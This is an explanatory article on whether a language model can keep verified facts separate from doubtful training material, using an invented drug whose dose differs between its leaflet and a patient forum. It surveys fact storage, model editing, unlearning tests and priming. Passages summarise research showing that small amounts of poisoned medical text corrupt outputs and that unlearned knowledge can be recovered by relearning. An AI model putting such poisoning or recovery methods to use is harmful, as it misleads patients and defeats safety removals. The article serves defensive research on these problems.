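# Separating high-confidence facts from low-confidence material inside a language model

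## What it means to keep two tiers of knowledge apart

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one by adjusting many numbers, called parameters or weights, until those probabilities fit a huge collection of documents. The collection usually mixes reference works and official records with rumours, guesses and mistakes, and the model learns from all of it with the same weights. Training on the doubtful part can therefore change the model's answers about the verified part.

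The high-confidence tier is the part of the training data that developers treat as verified, and the low-confidence tier is the part they treat as doubtful. Contamination occurs when training on low-confidence material makes the model's answers about high-confidence facts worse. Developers could avoid this by discarding the low-confidence material, but then the model would know nothing about its contents. The harder aim is to train on both tiers and keep them separate within the model.

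The example throughout is an invented drug, talvexine. Its official leaflet, which a regulator has checked, gives a maximum daily dose of 40 mg, while posts on a patients' forum give 60 mg. A developer may still want the forum in the training data, since patients often describe side effects there in words that no leaflet uses. But someone who asks the model for the maximum dose should get 40 mg. Such errors are a realistic concern in medicine. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues found that medical misinformation in just 0.001% of training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

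### How a transformer learns from text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest as a series of additions. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result back in. After any layer, the residual stream is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

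Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. For example, in "The maximum daily dose of talvexine is", an attention head can carry information about the drug's name to the last word, where the model has to predict the number. MLP layers work on each position separately. They consist of hidden units, called MLP neurons, each with an input vector that triggers it and an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Much of the research on where facts are stored focuses on these neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

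Training begins with random weights. The developers feed in real text and measure how poorly the model predicted it, normally with the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p} [ −log p̂(x) ]

Here p is the distribution of the training text and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Text that the model rated as likely adds little to the loss, and text that it rated as unlikely adds a lot. An algorithm then works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a small step the other way:

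θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and η for the size of the step. Pretraining is this loop run over the whole corpus. Fine-tuning runs the same loop for a shorter time on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually add further post-training, including reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards answers that score well.

### Why the weights keep no record of the source

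Suppose, for simplicity, that "40" and "60" are single tokens and that the documents agree word for word up to the number. If a share q of them end with 60 and the rest with 40, the average loss at that point is

−q log p̂(60) − (1 − q) log p̂(40)

and it is lowest when p̂(60) = q. With nine forum posts for every leaflet, the best-fitting model puts 90% of its probability on the wrong dose. A single update has the same character. When the document ends with 60, the gradient on the model's score for "60" is p̂(60) − 1, and when it ends with 40, the gradient is p̂(60). The author, the date and the regulator's approval appear in neither expression. They can influence the prediction only if they stand somewhere in the text before the number.

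The update also leaves no record of which weights it changed. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes standard training as mixing all sources into one set of weights, where several sources may have influenced any given parameter. These shared weights are parameters that every training document can update and every answer uses.

The calculation above assumes a model with no other reason to favour one number over the other. Training might still contain some pull towards correct answers, and Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for one. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and then measured

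share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σ P(false answers) )

over every error that his generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. With errors that all followed one false rule, models from 3.5 to 86 million parameters scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov traces the shortfall below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter. Frequency then decided the outcome. When wrong solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the model preferred the wrong answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

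A forum where everyone repeats 60 mg is more like the consistent error than the random one. If each poster had misremembered a different figure, the model would probably have favored the leaflet's figure a little more. Krestnikov's closest test to ordinary facts used Wikipedia paragraphs in which he swapped names consistently, so that every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and there too the models showed no preference for the true version. These results come from a single-author preprint on models far below commercial size, and in a corpus of a different design the correct answer did gain some advantage over one consistent false rule. The finding shouldn't be treated as a law, but it gives some reason to doubt that training will separate the two tiers by itself.

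Models can, however, pick up cues about the source when the text supplies them. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving each person two conflicting biographies in different styles. The model gave the higher probability to the newspaper-style version in 60.7% of comparisons with social-media style, and to the correctly spelled version in 59.5% of comparisons with a misspelled one. The researchers then attached invented newspaper names to the biographies and varied how often the rest of the data agreed with each group of names. With equal support the model showed almost no preference, and with unequal support it favoured whichever group agreed with the majority. They could also reverse the preference for newspaper style over novels by making the novels agree with the rest of the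 data nine times as often. The model had learned to use features of the source as a cue for agreement with other text. On a corpus with nine forum posts to each leaflet, the same mechanism could plausibly teach it to favour the forum.

### Three senses of confidence

The word "confidence" covers three different things here, and a barrier that respects one of them may ignore the others.

Before training, someone sorts sources into tiers by reliability, counting leaflets as verified and forum posts as unverified. A source's tier doesn't determine whether a particular claim in it is true. If new trials led the regulator to raise the limit to 60 mg, the posts would be right and the old leaflet wrong, although both documents would still be in their original tiers. A barrier between tiers can preserve what the leaflets state, whether or not it is correct.

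The model's own certainty is the probability that it gives to an answer, and the natural test of it is calibration, meaning roughly that answers given a probability of 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition. They take the set A of texts that the model rates above a fixed threshold and compare how much probability the model and the training distribution place on that set:

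δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |

They show that minimising cross-entropy tends to make δ small, and they cite published GPT-4 results in which the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. This calibration doesn't separate the tiers, because p is the distribution of the training text. If that text contains nine posts saying 60 mg for every leaflet with the correct dose, a model that gives 60 mg a probability of 90% matches its corpus perfectly, but its answer is still wrong.

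A model may also be unsure of the best-verified figure in its corpus. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that a model's recall of facts grows with its size and with how often a topic occurs in the training data. Kalai and colleagues derive a related bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. A dose that appears in only one leaflet is a fact of this kind. Since the model may also be very sure of a popular mistake, its certainty is a poor substitute for a tier label.

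A model that can judge a source may still not act on that judgement. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models simple factual questions along with dubious sources. The models recognised untrustworthy sources but still used them in their answers, and none of those tested ignored unreliable information altogether. These sources were in the prompt, and a model has even less information for judging sources in its training data.

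### The switched-off test

Suppose the developers have set some parameters aside for the forum. Reserved parameters like these belong to one tier, topic or source, and an operator can disable them. The switched-off test is to disable them and check whether the rest of the model behaves like the retrained reference, a model that the developers train from scratch without the low-confidence material. If it does not, the likely explanation is leakage, where information from the forum has ended up in parameters meant to be free of it.

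The standard comes from machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives the usual formal version. Let D be all the data, S the part to remove and A the training procedure. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model A(D) and should return a model close to A(D \ S), the result of training on everything except S. Because training involves chance, "close" refers to the two probability distributions over possible models. In the (ε, δ) form, the probability of any outcome under either distribution may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ (unrelated to the calibration gap above).

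Checking whether the model still produces "60 mg" at all would not show whether the forum's influence is gone. A model never trained on the forum might give 60 mg a fair probability because a related drug has that limit, and removing the forum should leave such a guess in place. Ghosal and colleagues found similar cases when they removed single Wikipedia articles. They scored each fact by a truth ratio, the probability of the article's answer divided by the average probability of plausible alternatives (adjusted for length), and counted a fact as known when the ratio exceeded 1. Some facts that occurred in only one article still scored above 1 in a model trained without that article. They classed these as inferred facts, which a clean removal preserves.

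The retrained reference requires a full training run, which *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) calls typically infeasible, so the direct comparisons come from fairly small models. Retraining also does not produce a single fixed reference. In experiments on image classifiers, *AI Engram* (2026) found that retrained models differing only in their random starting seed did not match one another exactly. A fair comparison therefore tests whether the switched-off model differs from a retrained one by more than two retrained models differ from each other.

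A model can also pass a test of ordinary questions when nothing has been removed, because the forum's claims may still be in the remaining weights, where normal prompts do not bring them out. The relearning test checks for this. The tester trains the switched-off model a little further and measures how fast the removed content returns, compared with a retrained reference given the same extra training. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a careful version of this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and then asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. In the drug example, the tester would fine-tune on the forum's doses for other medicines and then ask about talvexine. If the model quickly starts answering 60 mg again, that dose was probably never removed. Their procedure recovered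 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy with the unlearning methods of the time.

Later papers report similar findings. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data can be enough to bring back the target content, even when the data does not include it. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. In one experiment with the Harry Potter books, Ghosal and colleagues found that ten steps of fine-tuning undid a conventional unlearning method, while their own model, which had kept the books in separate neurons from the start, relearned them about as slowly as a model that had never seen them.

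### The switched-on test

A developer who keeps the forum material presumably means to use it, which requires the reserved parameters to be active. The switched-on test checks that answers about high-confidence facts stay the same when those parameters are active. For example, the model should still answer 40 mg when asked for the maximum dose. The test needs a companion check that the forum material is available when someone asks for it, because parameters that had learned nothing would also pass the switched-on test.

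Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, working at AE Studio with Anthropic, give an example in their report on Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, a method that confines chosen subjects to removable parts of a model. For comparison, they trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, on four subjects including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting the adapters, which is close to the switched-off test, removed the subjects nearly as well as never training on them, and the removal held up under further fine-tuning. But when the researchers ran all the adapters at once, which is close to the switched-on test, performance fell in every category.

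Conversely, an ordinary model might learn from the style of its documents to give the leaflet's figure whenever a question is plain. It would answer 40 mg, as required, but the forum's claims would be spread through the shared weights. If the posts turned out to be fabricated, there would be no separate part of the model to switch off to remove their influence.

These experiments separate data by subject or source. Separating it by confidence is probably harder, because virology and cybersecurity rarely give different answers to the same question, while the leaflet and the forum do, in sentences that may be identical until the number. Training on the forum lowers the loss by raising the probability of 60 where the verified answer is 40. Even if a method can remove a subject cleanly, we don't yet know whether it can hold two answers to the same question.

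### Where a barrier can go

Developers can label the training text by reliability, so that the model learns to connect each claim with the reliability of its source. They can reserve certain parameters and control which documents update them. They can train a separate module for each tier and combine the modules when the model runs. Or they can keep the doubtful claims out of the weights and put them in an external store, from which the system retrieves passages when they are relevant to a question.

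## How facts are stored in weights that everything shares

A barrier inside the model has to cover all the weights that store a claim. If a developer reserves some MLP neurons for the forum, switching them off removes "60 mg" only if the claim is stored entirely in those neurons. Research on how models store facts suggests that this will rarely happen by itself, because a single fact usually draws on many weights, and most of those weights also serve other facts.

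### Neurons as keys and values

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An influential account of what they do comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write an MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector that the layer receives at one position in the text, kᵢ is the input vector of neuron i, or its key, and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, or its value. The dot product x · kᵢ is large when the input resembles the key, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer compares the input with every key and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matched. In the simplest case, one neuron would have a key that matches text about talvexine's maximum dose and a value that raises the score for "40".

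To see what the keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6 per neuron. In the lower layers, the passages mostly shared wording, such as the final word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

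The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each output vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but few neurons simply store a next word. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. The prediction comes from the sum of the neurons' outputs, so a model could answer "40" even if no single neuron has "40" as its top word.

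### From the drug's name to the dose

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the layers work together to produce an answer. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, by disabling parts of the computation and measuring what changed. Their results suggest that recall has three steps.

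In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers measured this by taking the 50 words that scored highest for the vector at that position and calculating what share came from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Cancelling the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

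Attention then carries the relation ("maximum daily dose" in our example) to the last position of the prompt. When the researchers blocked that position from attending to the words outside the subject's name, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%.

In higher layers, attention heads extract the requested attribute from the subject's position and bring it to the last position. Blocking this path lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. At least one attention layer produced an update whose top word was the final answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, while at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%.

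This order matters for conflicting claims. In the prompt "Talvexine has a maximum daily dose of", the model's processing at the drug's name can't draw on the words that follow. The early layers would therefore probably retrieve side effects, the leaflet's dose and the forum's dose together, and the later layers would have to select among them. A system designed to use the forum's neurons for side effects but not for doses could not make that choice at the drug's name, because the words that show what is being asked come later.

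The selection may also be spread across several places. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that factual recall combines several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct attribute. If some mechanisms favoured 40 and others 60, the answer would depend on the total, and removing one that favoured 60 would leave the others in place.

Where facts are stored also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but found factual associations concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. A barrier that covers only MLP neurons may work less well in those models.

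### Tracing a fact and editing it

If researchers could locate a particular fact, a developer might be able to find the forum's claim after training and disable it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the internal vectors. Next, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one internal vector to its normal value. If the answer comes back, that vector carried information important for the fact.

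The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

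They then tried to rewrite facts at that place with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the neuron activity for a subject produces a new output. On GPT-2, ROME made the model prefer a chosen false answer in 100% of test cases and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the model preferred the correct answer to the inserted one 78.1% of the time before the edits and 75.4% after them. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same claims reduced that figure to 40.4%. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and two of the competing editing methods made the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist too.

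In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing with editing fact by fact and found almost no connection, even though ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them at several layers. If tracing shows where a fact is, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest traces. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, stronger traces were associated with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer except the last.

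Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is more useful for erasing a fact than for inserting a new one. Across this and several other kinds of edit, and with other editing methods, tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They didn't test this explanation, and their experiments cover only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They don't reject tracing altogether, because on average it correctly identified the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, and it may still show where information travels during a prediction.

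This makes searching for the two tiers after training look unreliable. A developer who traced "60 mg" to one layer and disabled the neurons there might leave other layers that can still supply it. The explanation Hase and colleagues propose is more encouraging for barriers set up before training. If many layers could hold a fact, training might be able to put it into parameters the developer has chosen.

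### Why one fact has no neuron of its own

A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature uses a pattern across many neurons and each neuron is part of many patterns. Researchers call this superposition. It lets a model hold more facts, but there may be no single neuron that corresponds to a given fact.

A team at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, tried to work out how a model stores one narrow kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers of a pretrained model that together mapped athletes' names to one of three sports with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. The simplest explanation was that certain neurons respond to a full name, such as "Michael Jordan", and output all the facts the model has stored about that person. These facts would be stored in superposition, with each neuron responding to several athletes and each athlete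 activating several neurons.

The team tested this by replacing the activity of one neuron at a time with its average value and measuring the effect on the model's recall of nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the same neurons supplied all nine, a neuron that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between effects on different facts were very low, except between the year he entered the professional league and the year he played in the Olympics. Cutting the connections between the five layers also damaged recall, which suggests that later layers built on the results of earlier ones.

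The team did find one neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Given one of each, it would be more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it contributed, but other neurons evidently did too. It also became active at the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". Switching it off to remove knowledge of baseball would therefore affect unrelated text and leave some of that knowledge in place.

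Google DeepMind's researchers considered the ambitious version of their project mostly a failure. Part of the difficulty is probably that a person's name doesn't determine which sport they play, so the model has no rule to learn and has to memorise each case. Training can fit such a list in many dense, irregular ways, and it doesn't favour one that people can read. The same applies to talvexine, whose name doesn't indicate whether the limit is 40 mg or 60 mg.

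Other researchers are more optimistic about reading neurons directly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity into more readable features. But separating high-confidence facts from low-confidence material requires finding every neuron that contributes to a given fact, such as a dose, and that is harder than describing what activates a neuron.

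### How one update disturbs other facts

The spread from one fact to another follows from simple algebra. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a store that turns a key vector into a value vector. Their key is the whole pattern of neuron activity for a subject, while in the earlier formula each neuron had its own key. To make W produce a new value v for the key k, one can use the update

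W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the update succeeds. For another key k′, the output changes by

W′k′ − Wk′ = (v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

The second key receives the same change, multiplied by its overlap with the first. If both keys have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so at a cosine of 0.3 the second key receives 30% of the change. Only a key at right angles to k is unaffected.

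Suppose the forum's claim raises the score of "60" relative to "40" by 2 points for talvexine, and that this layer's output reaches the final scores unchanged. A second drug, which the forum never mentioned, has a key whose cosine with talvexine's is 0.3, so its scores shift by 0.6 towards "60". If "40" was correct for that drug and led by 0.5, "60" now leads by 0.1 and the model starts giving the wrong answer.

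ROME modifies this update by replacing kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where the matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, represents the directions other keys use. The formula above is the special case in which C is the identity matrix. Using the estimated C reduces the change along directions that many other facts depend on. This limits damage to typical keys, but it can't protect a fact whose key closely resembles the edited one.

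Ordinary training writes to the weights in a similar way. For a layer that computes Wx, a step of gradient descent on one input x changes W by −η g xᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a key-value store of its training data. After many steps, the output for a new input x′ is

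W₀x′ − η Σₜ gₜ (xₜ · x′)

where W₀ is the starting matrix and t runs over the training inputs. Every past input, from either tier, influences the new answer in proportion to its overlap with x′. In a full transformer the vectors also change as other layers learn, so this formula describes the form of the stored information better than it predicts any particular answer.

### Adding up 100,000 facts

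Even very small overlaps can matter when there are many of them. Consider a matrix that stores N facts by simple addition:

W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix formed by multiplying a column vector by a row vector. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses a matrix of this kind to store how likely each word is to follow another, and notes that reading it works because the word vectors are nearly at right angles. If all keys and values have length 1, looking up fact j gives

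Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ)

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. If the keys are random and independent and have 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two keys averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. With 100,000 facts and random values, the interference has a typical length of √(100,000/4,096) ≈ 4.9, nearly five times the length of the correct value.

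That comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the interference is spread across all directions and its typical size along any one of them is only about 0.08. If every fact had its own random value, the right value would still score near 1, so a system could recognise it. Doses are harder to recognise because many drugs share them. If the 100,000 facts use only 100 different doses, with values at right angles to each other, about 1,000 facts share each dose. The interference on each dose's score has a typical size of √1000/64 ≈ 0.49. The largest of the 99 wrong scores will usually be around 1.2, which is higher than the correct score's average of 1.

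Real keys aren't random. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine of 0.3, but the keys of related drugs could plausibly be that similar. Their overlaps also have the same sign, so they add up. Ten related drugs with a cosine of 0.3 to talvexine's key, all with a limit of 60 mg, would together add 3 to the score for "60". Random overlaps partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of facts, while the total from consistent overlaps grows in proportion to the number of facts.

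A trained MLP does better than this simple matrix because its nonlinear function can cut off weak matches and gradient descent adjusts the stored vectors to reduce errors on the training data. Neither helps much when the leaflet and the forum post have the same wording up to the number. Their keys are then identical (cosine 1), so an update towards 60 applies in full to the leaflet's fact. Subjects such as virology and cybersecurity can have keys with little overlap, which probably makes them easier to separate.

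### How much room the weights have

Lack of space may not be why models mix facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store by training them on invented biographies with randomly chosen details, such as birthdays and employers. They calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to reach its accuracy, then divided by its number of parameters. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Adding junk to the training data can considerably reduce the number of bits stored per parameter.

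Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much the trained model would help to compress those strings. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 bits with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. This measure differs somewhat from that of Allen-Zhu and Li, who counted knowledge that a model could use to answer questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

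Recent papers also examine how few parameters can store a given number of facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the width a transformer needs to memorise a dataset perfectly grows only logarithmically with the number of items, over the range tested. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on its inputs, a transformer block can store F facts with a number of MLP parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate.

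The errors occur because the matrix stores the facts in overlapping form. The figures in the example suggest that lack of space is not the main obstacle. Choosing one of 100 equally likely doses takes about 6.6 bits, so the 100,000 doses amount to about 660,000 bits. The matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or nearly 17 million. At 2 bits each, it could hold about fifty times as much information.

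The same arithmetic suggests that reserved parameters could store a fair amount. If a developer set aside a tenth of a 7-billion-parameter model for the forum, and the rate of 2 bits per parameter held for that part, it could store about 1.4 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. A version with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for any one prediction, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. Models can evidently store knowledge in parameters that are inactive for most predictions, although these experiments did not assign experts to particular sources.

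A few groups have built fact-storing MLPs directly. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describe how to write chosen facts into an MLP without retraining. *MLPs are Hebbians* froze such an MLP, inserted it into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the network to use it. The constructed MLPs needed at most about three times as many parameters as MLPs that had learned the same number of facts by gradient descent. The experiments suggest that a fixed MLP can store facts for a network trained around it, which is roughly what a separate module for the forum would have to do. However, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports a trade-off between how many facts such an MLP can store and how usable they are to the surrounding transformer. The one-layer transformer in *MLPs are Hebbians* is also much simpler than a full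 language model.

Capacity figures don't show where training will put a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that with enough exposures, even transformers without any MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Even if the forum and the leaflets were assigned separate MLP neurons, attention could still learn facts from both, which would be leakage.

### What both tiers still share

In an ordinary transformer every part consists of shared weights:

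- The token embeddings carry the basic meaning of words and some facts about them. In their 2023 experiments, Geva and colleagues looked at the most informative token in each subject's name. Words related to the subject already made up 19.3% of its 50 top-ranked words in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, before any layer had done its work.

- The attention layers carry knowledge of how words relate to each other, but they also store facts. In 30.2% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, at least one head had the link between subject and answer in its own weights. These links lay in 150 different heads, and some heads held hundreds of them.

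- Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a layer uses it. It has few parameters and probably stores little factual knowledge. But because it divides by the overall size of the vector, a large output from neurons reserved for the forum would make the leaflet's contribution relatively smaller.

- Most MLP neurons carry parts of many facts along with patterns of wording and subject matter. A neuron that helps to recall talvexine's dose may also help with other drugs, or with text that has nothing to do with medicine.

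- The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary and carries knowledge of which tokens fit which final states of the residual stream. Every forum post that ends in "60" adjusts the vector for "60", and the model uses that same vector to score "60" as the answer for every other drug.

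## How new training data changes facts already learned

Suppose a model already gives 40 mg as talvexine's maximum dose, and its developer now trains it on the patients' forum. The training can do four kinds of damage:

- Overwriting changes the answer to the question that the new text is about. When someone asks for talvexine's maximum dose, the model now answers 60 mg.

- Spread carries the new claim to related prompts. The model starts to give 60 mg for other drugs, which the forum never mentioned.

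- General forgetting weakens facts that the new text doesn't touch, such as which company makes another drug. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting.

- A habit of answering without knowledge affects questions that the model has no answer to. It learns to name a dose for any drug, including drugs it knows nothing about.

Many experiments record only a fall in accuracy, which any of these could cause, so it takes further tests to tell them apart.

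### How a new word turns up in unrelated answers

The most detailed measurements of how new learning spreads to other contexts come from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which studied what a model does after learning a single text. After a model learns a word in one context, it becomes more likely to use that word in other contexts where it doesn't belong. The paper calls this effect priming, a term borrowed from psychology.

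The Outlandish dataset consists of 1,320 short texts generated with the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, three for each of four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten from each of 11 categories, which range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. For example, one text about hurricanes ends by linking joy to the colour vermilion.

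In each run, the researchers trained a model on one of these texts alongside ordinary data. The text took the place of one of the eight examples in a batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and measured how the probability of the keyword had changed. The priming score is

S_prime = E_T [ P_after(k | T) / P_before(k | T) ]

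and the memorisation score is

S_mem = P_after(k | c) / P_before(k | c)

where k is the keyword, T runs over the test openings, and c is the part of the learned text that comes before the keyword. Suppose that training on the forum raises the probability of "60" from 0.1% to 5% in a question about one other drug, and from 10% to 12% in a question about a second. The ratios are 50 and 1.2, so the priming score is 25.6. As the example shows, a high score can come mostly from prompts where the keyword was very unlikely to begin with. The researchers therefore also sampled text from the models and found that the keyword did appear more often. In some cases it displaced an answer that the model had been fairly sure of, with vermilion replacing grey as the colour of sand.

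Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts, including length and readability, to see which predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context before training. Learning the text usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Differences in how rare the keywords are can't fully explain it, because it also appeared among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, which had the same test openings and starting probabilities.

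The relationship was already clear after three presentations of a text, even when the researchers inserted it only once every 20 batches. But learning about vermilion influenced questions about countries or jobs much less than questions about colours.

Before seeing any forum posts, a model would probably give a common dose like 60 mg a probability well above the 0.001 threshold, so on these results it should prime other answers only weakly. A claim that the limit is 7,300 mg would be more likely to spread to other answers. Plausible errors may therefore do most of their damage by overwriting correct facts. However, the Outlandish experiments tracked words rather than doses, and each text appeared a few dozen times at most, while a real forum could repeat a claim thousands of times.

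Numbers can also spread from one claim to others. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, taught a model the false claim that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. The model then used the same digits for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Claims that contradicted common knowledge also lasted longer than ordinary statements or jumbled text. After seeing a false text only ten times, the model still retained some of its keywords 10,000 training steps later. A developer therefore can't rely on later training to remove the forum's claims.

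### Why priming happens is still unknown

Surprising texts may cause more priming because learning them requires a larger change to the model. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 takes a larger change than raising it from 0.1, and by the interference formula a larger change should also affect similar prompts more. If this explanation is right, memorisation and priming should grow together during training. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five gradient steps and found that the two were coupled in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. They write that they still don't know the mechanism. Until it is known, a developer can't assume that a barrier that limits priming in one model family will work the same way in another.

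Putting the texts in the prompt instead of training on them made the link between a keyword's initial probability and priming much weaker, although it remained visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". This somewhat supports keeping doubtful claims outside the weights, since a claim in a prompt changes no parameters and disappears when the conversation ends.

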